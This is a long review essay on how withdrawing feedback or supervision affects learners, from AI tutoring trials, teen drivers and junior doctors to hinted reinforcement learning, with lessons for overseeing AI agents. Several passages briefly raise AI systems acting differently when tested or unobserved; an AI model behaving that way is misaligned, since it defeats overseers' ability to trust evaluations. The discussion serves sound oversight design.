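For complex movements, more frequent feedback during practice can improve later performance without it. Fujii and colleagues taught 20 blindfolded volunteers to reach for a target along an unnatural path, similar to a hook punch in boxing. A tone grew louder the further their joints strayed from the right pattern. Half of the volunteers heard it on all 100 practice attempts and half on every other attempt. Those who had heard it every time were more accurate when tested without it, both immediately after practice and the next day. A likely reason is that the volunteers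 could not sense the right pattern on their own, so the other group had nothing to guide them on the silent practice attempts.

Marco-Ahulló, Villarrasa-Sapiña and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning*, had 60 young adults practise balancing on a seesaw 12 times, with feedback on none, a third, two thirds or all of the attempts. Only the two-thirds group improved significantly, which the researchers count in favour of the guidance hypothesis. But this is weak support for the idea that less feedback is better, because the groups did not differ significantly from one another at any test, and the group with feedback on a third of attempts did not improve significantly.

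People still need to be tested without help, even though this evidence rules out a general rule that less feedback teaches more. Fujii and colleagues, whose result contradicts the hypothesis, could find it only by switching the tone off.

### AI help in a mathematics class

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) used the same two phases in classrooms, with an AI system supplying the help. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked on practice problems and then took an exam without notes or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

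The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice problems. Some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others had GPT Base, a chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with safeguards. Its instructions included the correct solution and common mistakes, both supplied by teachers, and a direction to give hints without revealing the full answer.

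The published abstract reports that practice grades were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor, and that exam grades were 17% lower after GPT Base. These percentages are relative to the low scores of the group without AI, so the 17% drop is about five points out of 100. The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the underlying scores. In the table, the figure for each AI group is the average of the group without AI plus the estimated effect.

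| Help during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without help (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

A school that judged the three methods by practice scores would have put GPT Tutor far ahead and the textbook last. But on the exam, the textbook group did as well as the GPT Tutor group and better than the GPT Base group.

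Students with GPT Base seem to have mostly copied from it. Their most common request was for the answer, and GPT Base was right only about half the time. When it made a reasoning error on a practice problem, students scored lower on that problem, but Bastani and colleagues found no sign that these errors lowered scores on the matching exam problem. If students had been learning methods from the solutions, wrong methods should have misled them in the exam too. Students also copied arithmetic errors, which they should have been able to spot.

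The students did not notice the effect on their learning. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the others, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly believed they had done significantly better on the exam.

The experiment can't show which safeguard prevented the fall in exam scores, because GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in both withholding answers and having the right ones. It also didn't measure what students remembered a week later, since the exam was in the same session as the practice.

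The drop itself is less certain than the published paper suggests. Students in one class share a room and its interruptions, so several hundred students in a few dozen classes provide much less evidence than the same number of independent students would. When Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues re-analysed the data from 44 classrooms with a method suited to so few groups, the evidence no longer supported a drop after GPT Base. GPT Base may still have harmed learning, but chance could also explain the result.

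The mismatch between practice and exam results remains however this dispute is resolved. Students with GPT Tutor scored 36 points higher than the textbook group in practice but no higher in the exam that followed. GPT Tutor had good safeguards and caused no detectable harm, but its users' practice scores were still almost no indication of what they could do alone.

### Later experiments with AI help

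Three experiments by Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, come closest to a replication. In the first, adults recruited online solved 12 fraction problems. Some participants used an AI assistant that already had the solutions. The assistant was then removed without warning, and everyone had to solve three more problems alone. Those who had used the assistant solved 57% of these, compared with 73% for the control group.

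The researchers acknowledge a flaw in the comparison. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the assistant could meet that threshold by copying its answers. All exclusions together removed 41 of 163 people from the control group and 6 of 191 from the AI group, so more weak participants probably remained in the AI group.

The second experiment corrected this by excluding people based on a test they took before practice. The AI group then solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%, a smaller gap but still statistically significant. Most people in the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65%. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. This fits the copying explanation, but people chose how to use the assistant and were not paid more for correct solutions, so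 those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task.

Other experiments found that AI help improved later performance. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who could use AI scored about seven percentage points higher on an immediate test without it. A week later, they scored about four points higher and wrote better essays, again without AI.

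Most students who used AI worked with it as a tutor, for example by asking it to explain concepts. A small group, 9% of the AI users and probably fewer than ten people, had it write for them. This group handed in better essays than the control group in the first session, but a week later, without AI, their essays were no longer better. Because the group was so small, this result is little more than an illustration.

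*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) also found a benefit, among 334 university students preparing for an exam with money at stake. Some could use an AI tutor freely, while others first had to read the material on their own. Free access had the larger estimated effect, and the effect of restricted access was not statistically significant, so a restriction that sounds educationally sensible does not necessarily improve learning.

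The table gives the effects on unassisted performance in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean that people who had practised with AI did worse than those who had not. The figures for Fischer and colleagues come from Contractor and Reyes.

| Experiment | Help during practice | Effect once help was gone |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | GPT Base | -0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues | GPT Tutor | -0.01 |
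| Liu and colleagues, first experiment | Assistant with solutions | -0.42 |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Assistant with solutions | -0.19 |
| Contractor and Reyes, same day | Ordinary chatbots | 0.28 |
| Contractor and Reyes, a week later | Ordinary chatbots | 0.21 |
| Fischer and colleagues | Free access to tutor | 0.34 |
| Fischer and colleagues | Access after reading alone | 0.13 |

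Differences between the tasks probably explain part of the disagreement. A learner solving a fraction problem only has to produce the answer, so an assistant that supplies it leaves nothing to practice. A student who has to understand gene editing still has something to learn after the AI has explained it. Incentives may also matter. Contractor and Reyes told students in advance that they would be tested and that the results affected their pay, while Liu's participants weren't warned that they would lose the assistant. But incentives can't be the full explanation, because the Turkish exams counted toward students' grades and many students with GPT Base copied anyway.

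Across whole populations, the harms and benefits may roughly cancel out. *Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* (2026) compared American regions by how much ChatGPT use dropped over the summer holidays, which indicates how much students used it for school. It found no meaningful relation between the size of the drop and high-school test scores.

### The unsupported trial

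The experiments' results differ on whether help improves or damages learning, but in every experiment researchers could measure the effect only by removing the help. Anyone who plans to remove support permanently can first run a short trial in which the learner works alone and mistakes do little harm. The crash risk of new drivers is one reason to keep the stakes low.

The problem of the joint score also applies to a deployed AI model with fixed weights, although the guidance hypothesis itself does not. A team can solve part of this problem without a trial by recording what the agent proposed before anyone corrected it. In the example at the start of this section, that record would show mistakes in at least the 4% of tasks where reviewers caught one, while the finished work shows mistakes in only 1%.

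This record omits the mistakes that reviewers missed, and it can't show what would have followed from the ones they caught. These gaps affect many tasks, because an agent that makes a mistake in 2% of its steps will make at least one in about a third of 20-step tasks. A correction also usually stays in the text the agent works from, so it may improve later steps in the same session.

In a trial, the team could let the agent finish such tasks on a copy of the database without interruption, then check every result before using any. Approvals should resume after the trial until someone has read the results. The number of tasks needed depends on the error rate the team can accept. An agent that completes 100 tasks without an error could still have an error rate of about 3%.

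The choice of tasks also affects what a trial can detect. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues discuss a study in which medical trainees practised with advice from a biased AI system. When they later worked without it, they were slightly more accurate on the kinds of cases it had judged correctly, but they repeated its systematic error on others. A test with only the first kind of case would have shown a small benefit and no harm. A trial of a coding agent should likewise include the kinds of task on which reviewers used to step in, because their absence will matter most there. Some AI systems may act differently when tested, so the trial should also resemble ordinary work as closely as possible, with real requests and the agent's usual tools.

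## Field studies of adolescents, new drivers and junior doctors

A new driver's first months alone resemble such a trial, except that her mistakes can kill people. Until she gets her licence, an adult sits beside her, so her record reflects the adult's attention as well as her own, much as an AI agent's finished work reflects both the agent and its reviewers.

### The first months of driving alone

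Pnina Gershon and colleagues measured how teenagers' driving changes when they start driving without an adult. According to NIH's *Teen crash risk highest during first three months after getting driver’s license* (2018), they put cameras and software in the cars of 90 teenagers in Virginia and followed them from the learner's permit through their first year of independent driving. They also recorded 131 parents driving the same cars on similar roads.

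In their first three months with a licence, the teenagers had crashes and near misses at eight times the rate of their last three months on a permit. (A near miss was a crash avoided only by a last-moment manoeuvre.) They were also four times as likely to drive riskily, for instance by braking suddenly or turning hard.

Teenagers looked almost as safe as adults when they drove on a learner's permit with a parent beside them. Gershon and colleagues estimated their rate of crashes and near misses at 1.67 times the adult rate, with a margin of error from 0.98 to 2.82. In the first year of driving alone, the same teenagers' rate was 6.5 times the adult rate.

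Official records would have included very little of this. Rapaport, who covered the study for Reuters Health, reports that the teenagers had 148 near misses and 69 collisions over almost two years, or about one for every 2,260 miles they drove. The police learned of only nine crashes. A team that reviews an AI agent's work only after visible incidents may likewise see a small fraction of what went wrong.

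The rise reflects both the loss of supervision and changes in where, when and with whom teenagers drive once they have a licence. A new driver who takes friends home at midnight faces risks that she may never have met on a permit. No comparison group stayed supervised, so the researchers could not separate these causes. The combined figure is still useful for deciding whether to end supervision, because in practice the two changes come together. The same may be true of AI agents, if a team that stops approving their actions also starts to give them longer and harder jobs.

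Part of the protection seems to have come from the parent's presence. Gershon told Rapaport that even after teenagers had their licences, they drove more safely with a parent as a passenger, when the parent was presumably no longer teaching. The teenagers also took more risks in daylight and on dry roads than at night or on wet ones, which suggests that they were more careful when they thought conditions called for it. Lack of skill therefore can't explain all of the risky driving, because many of them could drive gently but didn't when alone on a clear day. A test of driving skill would have missed this, and a test of an AI system's capability would similarly miss a tendency to behave differently when nobody is checking.

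How the risk changed over the rest of the year is less clear. Rapaport reports that it was highest in the months right after licensing. But according to NIH's summary, the rate of crashes and near misses did not decline over the first year, while risky driving declined modestly. The researchers had expected a steady decline if the teenagers were learning from experience. With so few drivers, they could easily have missed a moderate decline.

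Much larger records from Australia do show a fall. Moore and Morris (2022), in *Shaping the Habits of Teen Drivers*, linked every young driver's licence in New South Wales to police crash reports. Before a 2007 change in the law, crashes fell from 8,662 per 100,000 driver-years in the first three months of driving alone to 4,294 in the last three months of the first year. After four years the rate was 69% below its starting level. These figures cover only crashes serious enough for the police to record, so the two studies don't measure quite the same thing. But the Australian crash rate halved within the first year, and I would be surprised if Virginia's teenagers learned nothing in theirs.

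A deployed model with fixed weights has no such learning curve, so a team can't treat its early failures as a necessary step toward later competence.

Gershon's explanation for the jump is that "there are some skills that teenagers cannot learn until they are on their own". If a father always says "watch that cyclist", his daughter never has to spot the cyclist herself. The guidance hypothesis makes a similar prediction about constant feedback. Some Australian evidence fits this view. Moore and Morris cite two studies of what happened when New South Wales raised the required hours of supervised practice from 50 to 120. Neither found a change in crashes, although one found that the original 50-hour requirement had reduced crashes. Supervised practice may therefore teach a lot at first and little after that. However, Virginia Tech's *New study* (2025) reports that teenagers who practise with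 a parent or other licensed driver have fewer crashes once they drive alone, though families that practise a lot may also be more careful in other ways.

If new drivers can learn some skills only by driving alone, they can't learn those skills during a longer permit period. The alternative is to let them drive alone where mistakes are least likely to be fatal.

### Graduated licensing

Graduated licensing does this in three stages. A learner first drives only under supervision, then alone but with limits on night driving, young passengers or both, and finally without restrictions. All 50 American states adopted such laws between 1996 and 2011, according to NIH's *Graduated drivers licensing programs reduce fatal teen crashes* (2011), so Gershon's teenagers probably had the eightfold rise despite living under one. (Regulators also issue permits for driverless cars in stages.)

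The limits target the most dangerous trips. Moore and Morris cite an estimate that American teenagers are over 50 times as likely to die per mile when driving late at night with several friends as when driving alone by day.

*Graduated driver licensing and motor vehicle crashes involving teenage drivers* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) pooled studies from 11 American states and one Canadian province. It found that where graduated licensing was in place, 16-year-olds had 22% fewer crashes with injuries or deaths, and 17-year-olds had 6% fewer.

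These rates count crashes per teenager, including teenagers who don't drive. A law that keeps 16-year-olds off the road will lower the rate even if those who do drive are no safer. Moore and Morris, citing earlier American research, say that most of the reduction came from keeping teenagers off the road, and that the restrictions had no effect on crashes after they ended. If so, the laws protected teenagers mainly by delaying their driving, so it matters what happens after the delay.

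### Does the risk move to age 18?

Scott Masten, Robert Foss and Stephen Marshall studied fatal crashes in all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1986 to 2007. They compared periods when a state restricted both night driving and passengers with periods when it had no graduated licensing. Under the restrictions, 16-year-olds had 26% fewer fatal crashes but 18-year-olds had 12% more, according to the abstract in the State of Connecticut's *Journal of the American Medical Association Issues Report* (2011).

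In the table, a ratio below 1 means fewer crashes with graduated licensing, and the brackets give the margin of error.

| Age | Masten and colleagues: fatal crashes | Zhu and colleagues: crashes with injuries or deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.74 (0.65–0.84) | 0.78 (0.72–0.84) |
| 17 | 0.91 (0.83–1.01) | 0.94 (0.93–0.96) |
| 18 | 1.12 (1.01–1.23) | 1.00 (0.95–1.04) |
| 19 | 1.05 (0.98–1.13) | – |
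| 16 to 19 combined | 0.97 (0.92–1.03) | – |

MDedge's *Graduated Driver Licensing Cuts Younger Teens' Fatal Crashes* reports Masten's estimates of 1,348 fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers and 1,086 more among 18-year-olds, so the increase at 18 offset about four fifths of the reduction at 16.

Zhu and colleagues found no increase at 18. But they call their results exploratory, and only four of the studies they reviewed covered that age. They counted injuries as well as deaths and left out national studies like Masten's. The two analyses' margins of error at 18 overlap slightly, so both are compatible with a small increase in fatal crashes.

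Even if the increase is real, its cause is unclear. Restricted teenagers may reach 18 with less experience of driving at night or with friends. Or some teenagers may wait until 18, when most states no longer apply the restrictions, and start driving with no staged practice. NHTSA's *Meta-Analysis of Graduated Driver Licensing Laws* (2015) points out that 18-year-old drivers include both people who went through the stages and people who never did. Crash rates by age therefore can't distinguish between these explanations.

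Comparing drivers by the age at which they were licensed helps somewhat. Medical Xpress (2022) describes a study by Elizabeth Walshe and colleagues in which people licensed at 17 had 19% fewer crashes in their first two months than people licensed at 18, and 6% fewer over the first year. Applicants aged 16 failed the road test 22% of the time, and those aged 18 failed 37% of the time. Walshe credits the training and licensing requirements that older applicants did not have to meet. However, people who wait until 18 may differ in other ways, such as having no family car to practise in. GHSA, the association of state road-safety offices, was still planning research on the question in June 2025 (*Causal Factors Associated with Higher Crash Rates Among Young Drivers*, 2025).

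New Jersey closed the gap by applying its restrictions to all new drivers under 21. IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, says the state's system also reduces crashes among 18-year-olds. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2017) is more doubtful about extending the rules elsewhere, because graduated licensing already has a smaller effect at 17 than at 16.

People may skip the stages by waiting two years. This matters for AI systems because avoiding a restriction on them may take only minutes. If a company makes new agents earn their permissions in one tool but lets staff run the same agents freely in another, impatient staff will probably use the second tool.

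### Clean records and narrow restrictions

Some states let a driver advance only with a clean driving record, so advancement depends on a measured result as well as a date. NHTSA found that crash rates fell by 21% among 16-year-olds under programmes with this rule, but they fell by similar amounts under programmes with quite different features, such as 22% under those that allowed an intermediate licence at 16. States adopt several of these features at once, so nobody can tell how much the clean-record rule contributed.

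A clean record is weak evidence that a new driver is ready for fewer restrictions, because nearly every new driver has one. Even at the high crash rate of the first three months in New South Wales, about 98 in 100 new drivers would get through those months without a police-recorded crash. Traffic violations add some information, but mostly about drivers whom the police happened to see.

New South Wales had better results with a narrow restriction. From July 2007, first-year drivers could not carry two or more passengers under 21 between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. Such trips had accounted for 2.8% of first-year drivers' crashes but 18.3% of the deaths. Moore and Morris compared changes in night-time crashes with changes in daytime ones to account for other reforms that took effect the same month. They estimate that the ban cut the targeted crashes by 57%, and deaths and hospital admissions from them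 by 58%.

The ban did not reduce the number of teenagers who got a licence, and Moore and Morris found no sign that it slowed the development of driving skills. Night-time crashes with several passengers stayed lower in drivers' second and third years, when the ban no longer applied. The drivers made fewer trips of this kind, apparently because they had never got into the habit, and don't seem to have become more skilful.

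An AI agent with fixed weights won't form a habit in this way, so its overseers should expect the benefit of a restriction to end when the restriction does. The targeting applies better to AI agents. If a few kinds of action, such as deleting customer data, account for most of the possible damage, a team can keep approvals for those and lose little time. But the team needs to know which actions they are, and New South Wales had years of crash records to work from.

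### Entrusting junior doctors with one task at a time

Hospitals can't keep trainees away from dangerous work in the same way, because patients need treatment at night too. Instead, medical educators try to match supervision to the trainee and the task. In 2005, the Dutch educator Olle ten Cate proposed dividing a doctor's work into "entrustable professional activities", such as admitting a patient with a common illness or handing over patients at the end of a shift.

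For each activity, a supervisor places the trainee on an entrustment scale, usually with five levels. At the lowest level, the trainee only watches. At the next three, she does the task with a supervisor in the room, then with one available nearby, then without supervision. At the highest level, she supervises others. A resident (a doctor in specialist training) might admit patients alone but still need a supervisor in the room for a difficult procedure.

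Supervisors use some scales to record how much they had to step in, and others to judge how much supervision the trainee will need next time. The second judgment is harder, since the next patient may be sicker. It also depends on both the trainee's skill and whether she admits what she hasn't checked and calls for help when she needs it.

In practice, a junior doctor's independence also depends on which supervisor is on duty. *Association between independent practice time and patient outcomes in the emergency department*, a study of residents at three hospitals in Taiwan, notes that supervising doctors vary considerably in how much autonomy they grant.

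Granting permission by task suits AI agents well, and several of the proposed rules for promoting agents do this. But supervisors of doctors can assume that a resident who can manage heart failure can also take a blood pressure, because nearly everyone finds the second task easier. AI systems sometimes fail at tasks that people find much easier than the ones the systems do well, so a team has less reason to assume that an agent that succeeds at a hard task will also succeed at easier ones.

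### A trial of closer supervision

Kathleen Finn and colleagues tested whether more supervision on a hospital ward makes patients safer. Their crossover trial at Massachusetts General Hospital involved 22 attending physicians, the senior doctors responsible for patients' care, and 1,259 patients over nine months. Each attending gave standard supervision for two weeks and closer supervision for another two, in random order. Because the same attendings gave both kinds of supervision, differences in their ability could not alone explain a difference in results.

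Under standard supervision, the attending met every newly admitted patient but afterwards heard about them in a meeting room, according to Frank in *#KeyLIMEPodcast 187*. Under closer supervision, the attending also joined the team's daily rounds to see patients already on the ward. According to the trial's registry entry at MedPath, nurses searched the records for possible errors, and doctors classified them without knowing which kind of supervision the patient's team had received.

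The teams made 107.6 errors per 1,000 patient-days under standard supervision and 91.1 under closer supervision. This difference of about 15% was not statistically significant (p = .21). Physician's Weekly quotes Finn as saying that deaths, transfers to intensive care and length of stay did not differ significantly either.

Closer supervision did change how the trainees behaved and felt. Interns, in their first year after medical school, spoke for an average of 55 minutes on rounds when an attending was present and 64 minutes when not, though the rounds took equally long. 72% of interns felt autonomous with an attending present, compared with 91% without. However, all of the attendings rated the care highly when they joined rounds, compared with 80% when they stayed away, though the error rates don't show whether their presence made the care better.

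Finn concludes that hospitals should not assume more supervision is always better. That is fair, but the trial doesn't rule out an effect on errors. A rough calculation from the published margins suggests that closer supervision could have done anything from reducing errors by about a third to increasing them by about a tenth. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a 40% difference, which Frank finds hard to justify. They would have needed about five times as much data to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of 15%. On a ward with 20 patients, a 15% difference would mean one error fewer every three days, although nearly all the errors in the trial did little harm.

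The setting also limits how widely the result applies. Frank points out that the hospital chose 22 of its 24 top-rated teachers and avoided the summer, when new interns arrive. Ciarkowski adds that the programme already emphasised residents' autonomy, so its trainees may have been more used than most to working without an attending. Closer supervision would probably help most in July, with ordinary teachers and interns in their first week.

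Even under standard supervision, an experienced doctor had seen every patient and stayed available. So the trial gives some evidence that a hospital with good teachers can remove one layer of checking without a large rise in errors while another layer stays in place. A software team could draw a similar lesson about dropping one of two reviews, but not about dropping both.

Adding supervisors doesn't always make trainees feel worse. *A Controlled Investigation of Optimal Internal Medicine Ward Team Structure* describes a public hospital in Los Angeles County that split some ward teams so that each attending had two or three trainees instead of five. Patients' outcomes did not differ, but the trainees rated their education higher. They got more of a teacher's time, whereas Finn's interns had an observer added to rounds they were used to running themselves.

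### Parents who withdraw early

Hospitals and licensing bodies decide in advance when to loosen supervision, but parents often loosen it without a plan, and some do so because supervising has become too difficult. Dishion, Nelson and Bullock (2004), in *Premature adolescent autonomy*, studied families in which parents of high-risk teenagers reduced their guidance when faced with problem behaviour and the influence of delinquent friends.

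Dishion and colleagues used data on 206 boys from the Oregon Youth Study. Researchers videotaped the boys in set tasks and rated both their friendships and how their parents managed them, which avoided relying on what parents and teenagers say about themselves. Dishion and colleagues then estimated how each family's management changed during adolescence and compared that change with the boy's behaviour at 18.

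Parents of boys whose antisocial behaviour had started early and persisted reduced their management around puberty, while parents of well-adjusted boys kept it at a high level throughout adolescence. A plan based on competence would do the reverse, since the boys who had given the least reason for trust got more freedom. Boys who had delinquent friends and whose parents reduced their management were the most likely to use marijuana and commit antisocial acts at 18.

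The boys' behaviour may have caused the withdrawal instead of resulting from it. A mother who has argued with her son about his friends for two years may give up because nothing works, and he may have been heading for trouble whatever she did. Dishion and colleagues agree that parents withdraw in response to problem behaviour, but they argue that the withdrawal then makes the behaviour worse. They observed friendships at 14, before the outcomes at 18, but this order doesn't prove their argument. A boy whose problems were getting worse for some other reason could have driven his parents away and got into trouble later. To test whether withdrawal does harm, researchers would have to help a randomly chosen group of parents to keep supervising and see whether their sons did better.

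*Fragile Connectedness in Caregiver‐Adolescent Relationships Confers Risk for Diminished Well‐Being* (2026) describes moderate declines in parents' involvement as typical of adolescence, with large differences between families. Too much supervision may also do harm. *The Association between Parental Psychological Control, Deviant Peer Affiliation, and Internet Gaming* cites a study that followed 497 Dutch adolescents and found that excessive parental supervision predicted more contact with delinquent friends. But the causation may run the other way, because parents who dislike their child's friends have a reason to supervise more.

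The same problem affects comparisons between AI systems in use. If teams give more freedom to agents that already work well, the least supervised agents will have the best records, even if supervision prevents errors. If a team stops checking a troublesome agent because its reviewers are worn out, the records will make reduced supervision look worse than it is. A team can distinguish these cases by recording, each time it reduces oversight, whether the reason was the agent's results or the reviewers' workload.

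## Training experiments in which AI systems get less or weaker guidance

Researchers who train AI systems can avoid this problem by giving identical copies of a model different amounts of guidance and then testing all of them without it. Schools and hospitals can't do that with people. AI systems are also more like human learners during training than in use, because training changes their weights. Too much help during training can therefore do lasting harm to a model, as it can to a student.

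The experiments use two kinds of training. In imitation learning, training adjusts a model's weights until its choices come close to those a teacher made in many recorded situations. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts without being shown what to do. A program gives each attempt a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

### Learning from the teacher's path and from one's own mistakes

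A model trained only to imitate learns only from the situations its teacher got into. For example, a computer might learn to steer a racing kart from recordings of a skilled player. The player stays near the middle of the track, so the recordings contain almost nothing about driving at the edge. If the computer drifts outward, it has had little or no training for that situation, so it is likely to make another mistake and drift further.

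*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how a learner that errs with probability ε in the situations the teacher meets can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps, not just Tε. On a task with 100 steps, a learner that errs 1% of the time will make an average of one mistake if it recovers from each mistake at once, but about 37 if its first mistake makes every later step go wrong too.

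Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The teacher first does the task, and the learner trains on a recording of it. Then the learner does the task itself, and the teacher notes what the right action would have been in each situation the learner reached, including those it reached by mistake. The learner trains again on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats.

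Ross and colleagues tested this on a kart track that floats in space, so a bad driver falls off. With imitation alone, the program did not improve no matter how many laps the human player recorded, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, it almost never fell off after five rounds of training and never after 15. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the imitating program kept getting stuck against obstacles because its teacher always jumped well before reaching them and so never showed how to get free.

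Gershon's explanation for why new drivers crash is that they can't learn some skills until they drive alone. The same explanation fits these programs well, because they had to get into trouble on their own before anyone could teach them how to recover.

DAgger lets the teacher keep control for a share of the steps in the early rounds, and the Mario experiment also compared different speeds of withdrawing that control. When the teacher gave up all control after the first round, the program later got an average of 2,980 units into a stage of about 4,250. When the teacher's share halved each round, the program averaged 3,030 units. When the share fell by only a tenth each round, the program learned more slowly and was still improving when the experiment ended. Halving was the best of nine rates the researchers tried, so its small lead over immediate withdrawal may be luck.

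Quickly withdrawing the teacher's control did no harm in this experiment, but the teacher kept correcting the learner in every round. The experiment therefore supports handing over control early while someone keeps reviewing the results. It did not test removing the reviewer.

### Hints that stop when the model succeeds

Developers now train language models in mathematics largely by reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a problem, often eight, and a program scores each final answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common method called GRPO then compares each score with the group's average. If one attempt in eight is right, the average is 0.125. The right attempt is 0.875 above it and the others are 0.125 below, so training makes the right one more likely and the others slightly less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average, and the model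 learns nothing from the problem.

Training therefore stalls on the hardest problems. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaf-GRPO*, call this the "learning cliff" and use temporary hints to get past it. Their method works as follows:

1. Before training, a stronger model turns the reference solution to each problem into three hints. One names the concept or formula needed, one outlines a plan, and one gives concrete calculation steps. Each hint has four parts.
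2. For about the first 15% of training, the model gets no hints.
3. After that, hints become available for a problem when all eight attempts at it fail.
4. The model gets the first part of the most abstract hint and tries again. If it fails, it gets the next part, and so on through the plan and the calculation steps, until it answers correctly or the hints run out.
5. The correct answer replaces one of the eight failures, so that the group again contains a difference to learn from.

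The method withdraws hints based on the model's performance, not on a fixed schedule. Whenever a problem comes up again, the model first tries it eight times without hints, and gets them again only if all eight attempts fail.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with and without this method, then tested both versions without hints on seven sets of mathematics problems. The model averaged 50.9% when trained with the method and 45.2% when trained without it. Four other models gained between 2.7 and 3.9 points.

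The gain of 5.7 points probably overstates the method's benefit. Three quarters of it comes from the three smallest tests. One of these has only 30 competition problems, so the rise from 30.0% to 43.3% means four more correct answers. On the largest test, with 675 problems, the gain was two points. The researchers also compared different settings of the method on these same tests. Still, all five models improved, which would be hard to explain by luck.

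The hint-free period at the start seems to matter. When hints were available from the first step, the average was 46.2%, hardly better than with no hints at all. Any hint-free period between 10% and 40% of training gave an average of at least 49.5%. Zhang and colleagues think that many early failures are superficial, such as a wrongly formatted answer, and that help at this stage makes the model dependent. (More than half of the difference again comes from a few problems in the 30-problem test, though a smaller model showed the same pattern.)

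Beginners in the 2007 circuit experiment did best when they saw complete solutions first, which seems to contradict this. But a language model has already processed a great deal of mathematical text when this kind of training starts, so it may be closer to the students who did better when they went straight to unaided problems.

### Constant, scheduled and adaptive hints

*Teach to Learn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the best comparison of ways to withdraw hints. When Qwen3-8B failed a problem, it wrote itself a hint from the reference solution and tried again. The researchers varied how much these hinted attempts counted in training. Under the adaptive rule, the weight depended on the share of problems the model never solved, among those it could not yet solve reliably. The rule raised this share to the fifth power, so the weight fell much faster than the share did. Before scaling,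 a share of 80% gives a weight of 0.33 and a share of 50% gives 0.03.

When tested without hints, the model averaged 53.8% after adaptive withdrawal, 51.3% when the weight fell in stages on a fixed schedule, and 48.3% when the weight fell linearly. With a constant weight, it averaged 45.0%, less than the 47.6% it reached after training with no hints.

Wang and colleagues call the cause "hinted reward shift". When the model can't solve a problem alone, it learns nothing from its unaided attempts but still learns from its hinted ones, so training increasingly goes into solving problems with a hint. The researchers found that the weight changes that improved hinted solving were often nearly at right angles to those that improved unaided solving, so progress at one did little for the other. Giving the model several hints per problem sped up its early progress but made its unaided results worse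 later.

The guidance hypothesis made much the same prediction about people, but the evidence for it was poor. The evidence is better for language models, particularly when the help gives away the answer. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026) trained a model that always saw the full solution. The model copied the result, so its training scores rose quickly while its answers shrank to a few words, and it did badly without the solution. In a simplified simulation, a model trained this way fell to 1%, the level of guessing, once the solution was removed. The Turkish students who copied from GPT Base also had a gap between their practice and test results, but it was much smaller.

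Phan and colleagues propose a method close to the contingent rule that David Wood and colleagues tried with the pyramid puzzle. The method cuts each solution into segments to use as hints, adds one after the model fails completely, and removes one after any success. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 26.8% on four mathematics tests, compared with 19.7% without hints.

Leaving hints in place does not always do so much damage. In *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model with hints throughout, and its average score rose from 55.5% to 60.8%. When they instead removed the hints on a fixed schedule, starting with the least important, the model averaged 62.6%.

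The table gives average scores without hints. They are comparable only within a row, since the models and tests differ.

| Study | Trained without hints | Hints kept throughout | Hints withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 45.2 | – | 50.9 (after success) |
| Wang and colleagues | 47.6 | 45.0 | 48.3 and 51.3 (schedules), 53.8 (adaptive) |
| Phan and colleagues | 19.7 | – | 26.8 (adaptive) |
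| Fang and colleagues | – | 60.8 | 62.6 (schedule) |

Removing guidance also helped on tasks without a single right answer. *RISE-RL* (2026) describes training a model to write and to answer health questions. With permanent guidance, the model's writing score fell 2.8 points from its peak, but it kept improving when the guidance was removed early. Removing the guidance at either step 40 or step 100 gave better results than training without any, so the exact timing was not critical.

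The evidence that withdrawal of guidance should depend on the model's results is weaker. The adaptive rule in *Teach to Learn* beat the best schedule by 2.5 points, but the researchers had tried three versions of it, so some of this lead may come from tuning. *Learning from Unreachable Rewards* (2026), on systems that recommend products, favours setting the length of each hint once, from a test before reinforcement learning starts, and keeping it fixed, arguing that hints that change during training also change what the model is learning to do. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) says that nobody has settled when and how a schedule should advance. Research on adaptive fading in classrooms is about as unsettled.

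*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), which adjusts how much of the solution the model sees for each problem, found little benefit when the model had already memorised much of the task. This resembles expertise reversal but is milder, because the extra help did not set the models back, whereas it did set back the advanced students.

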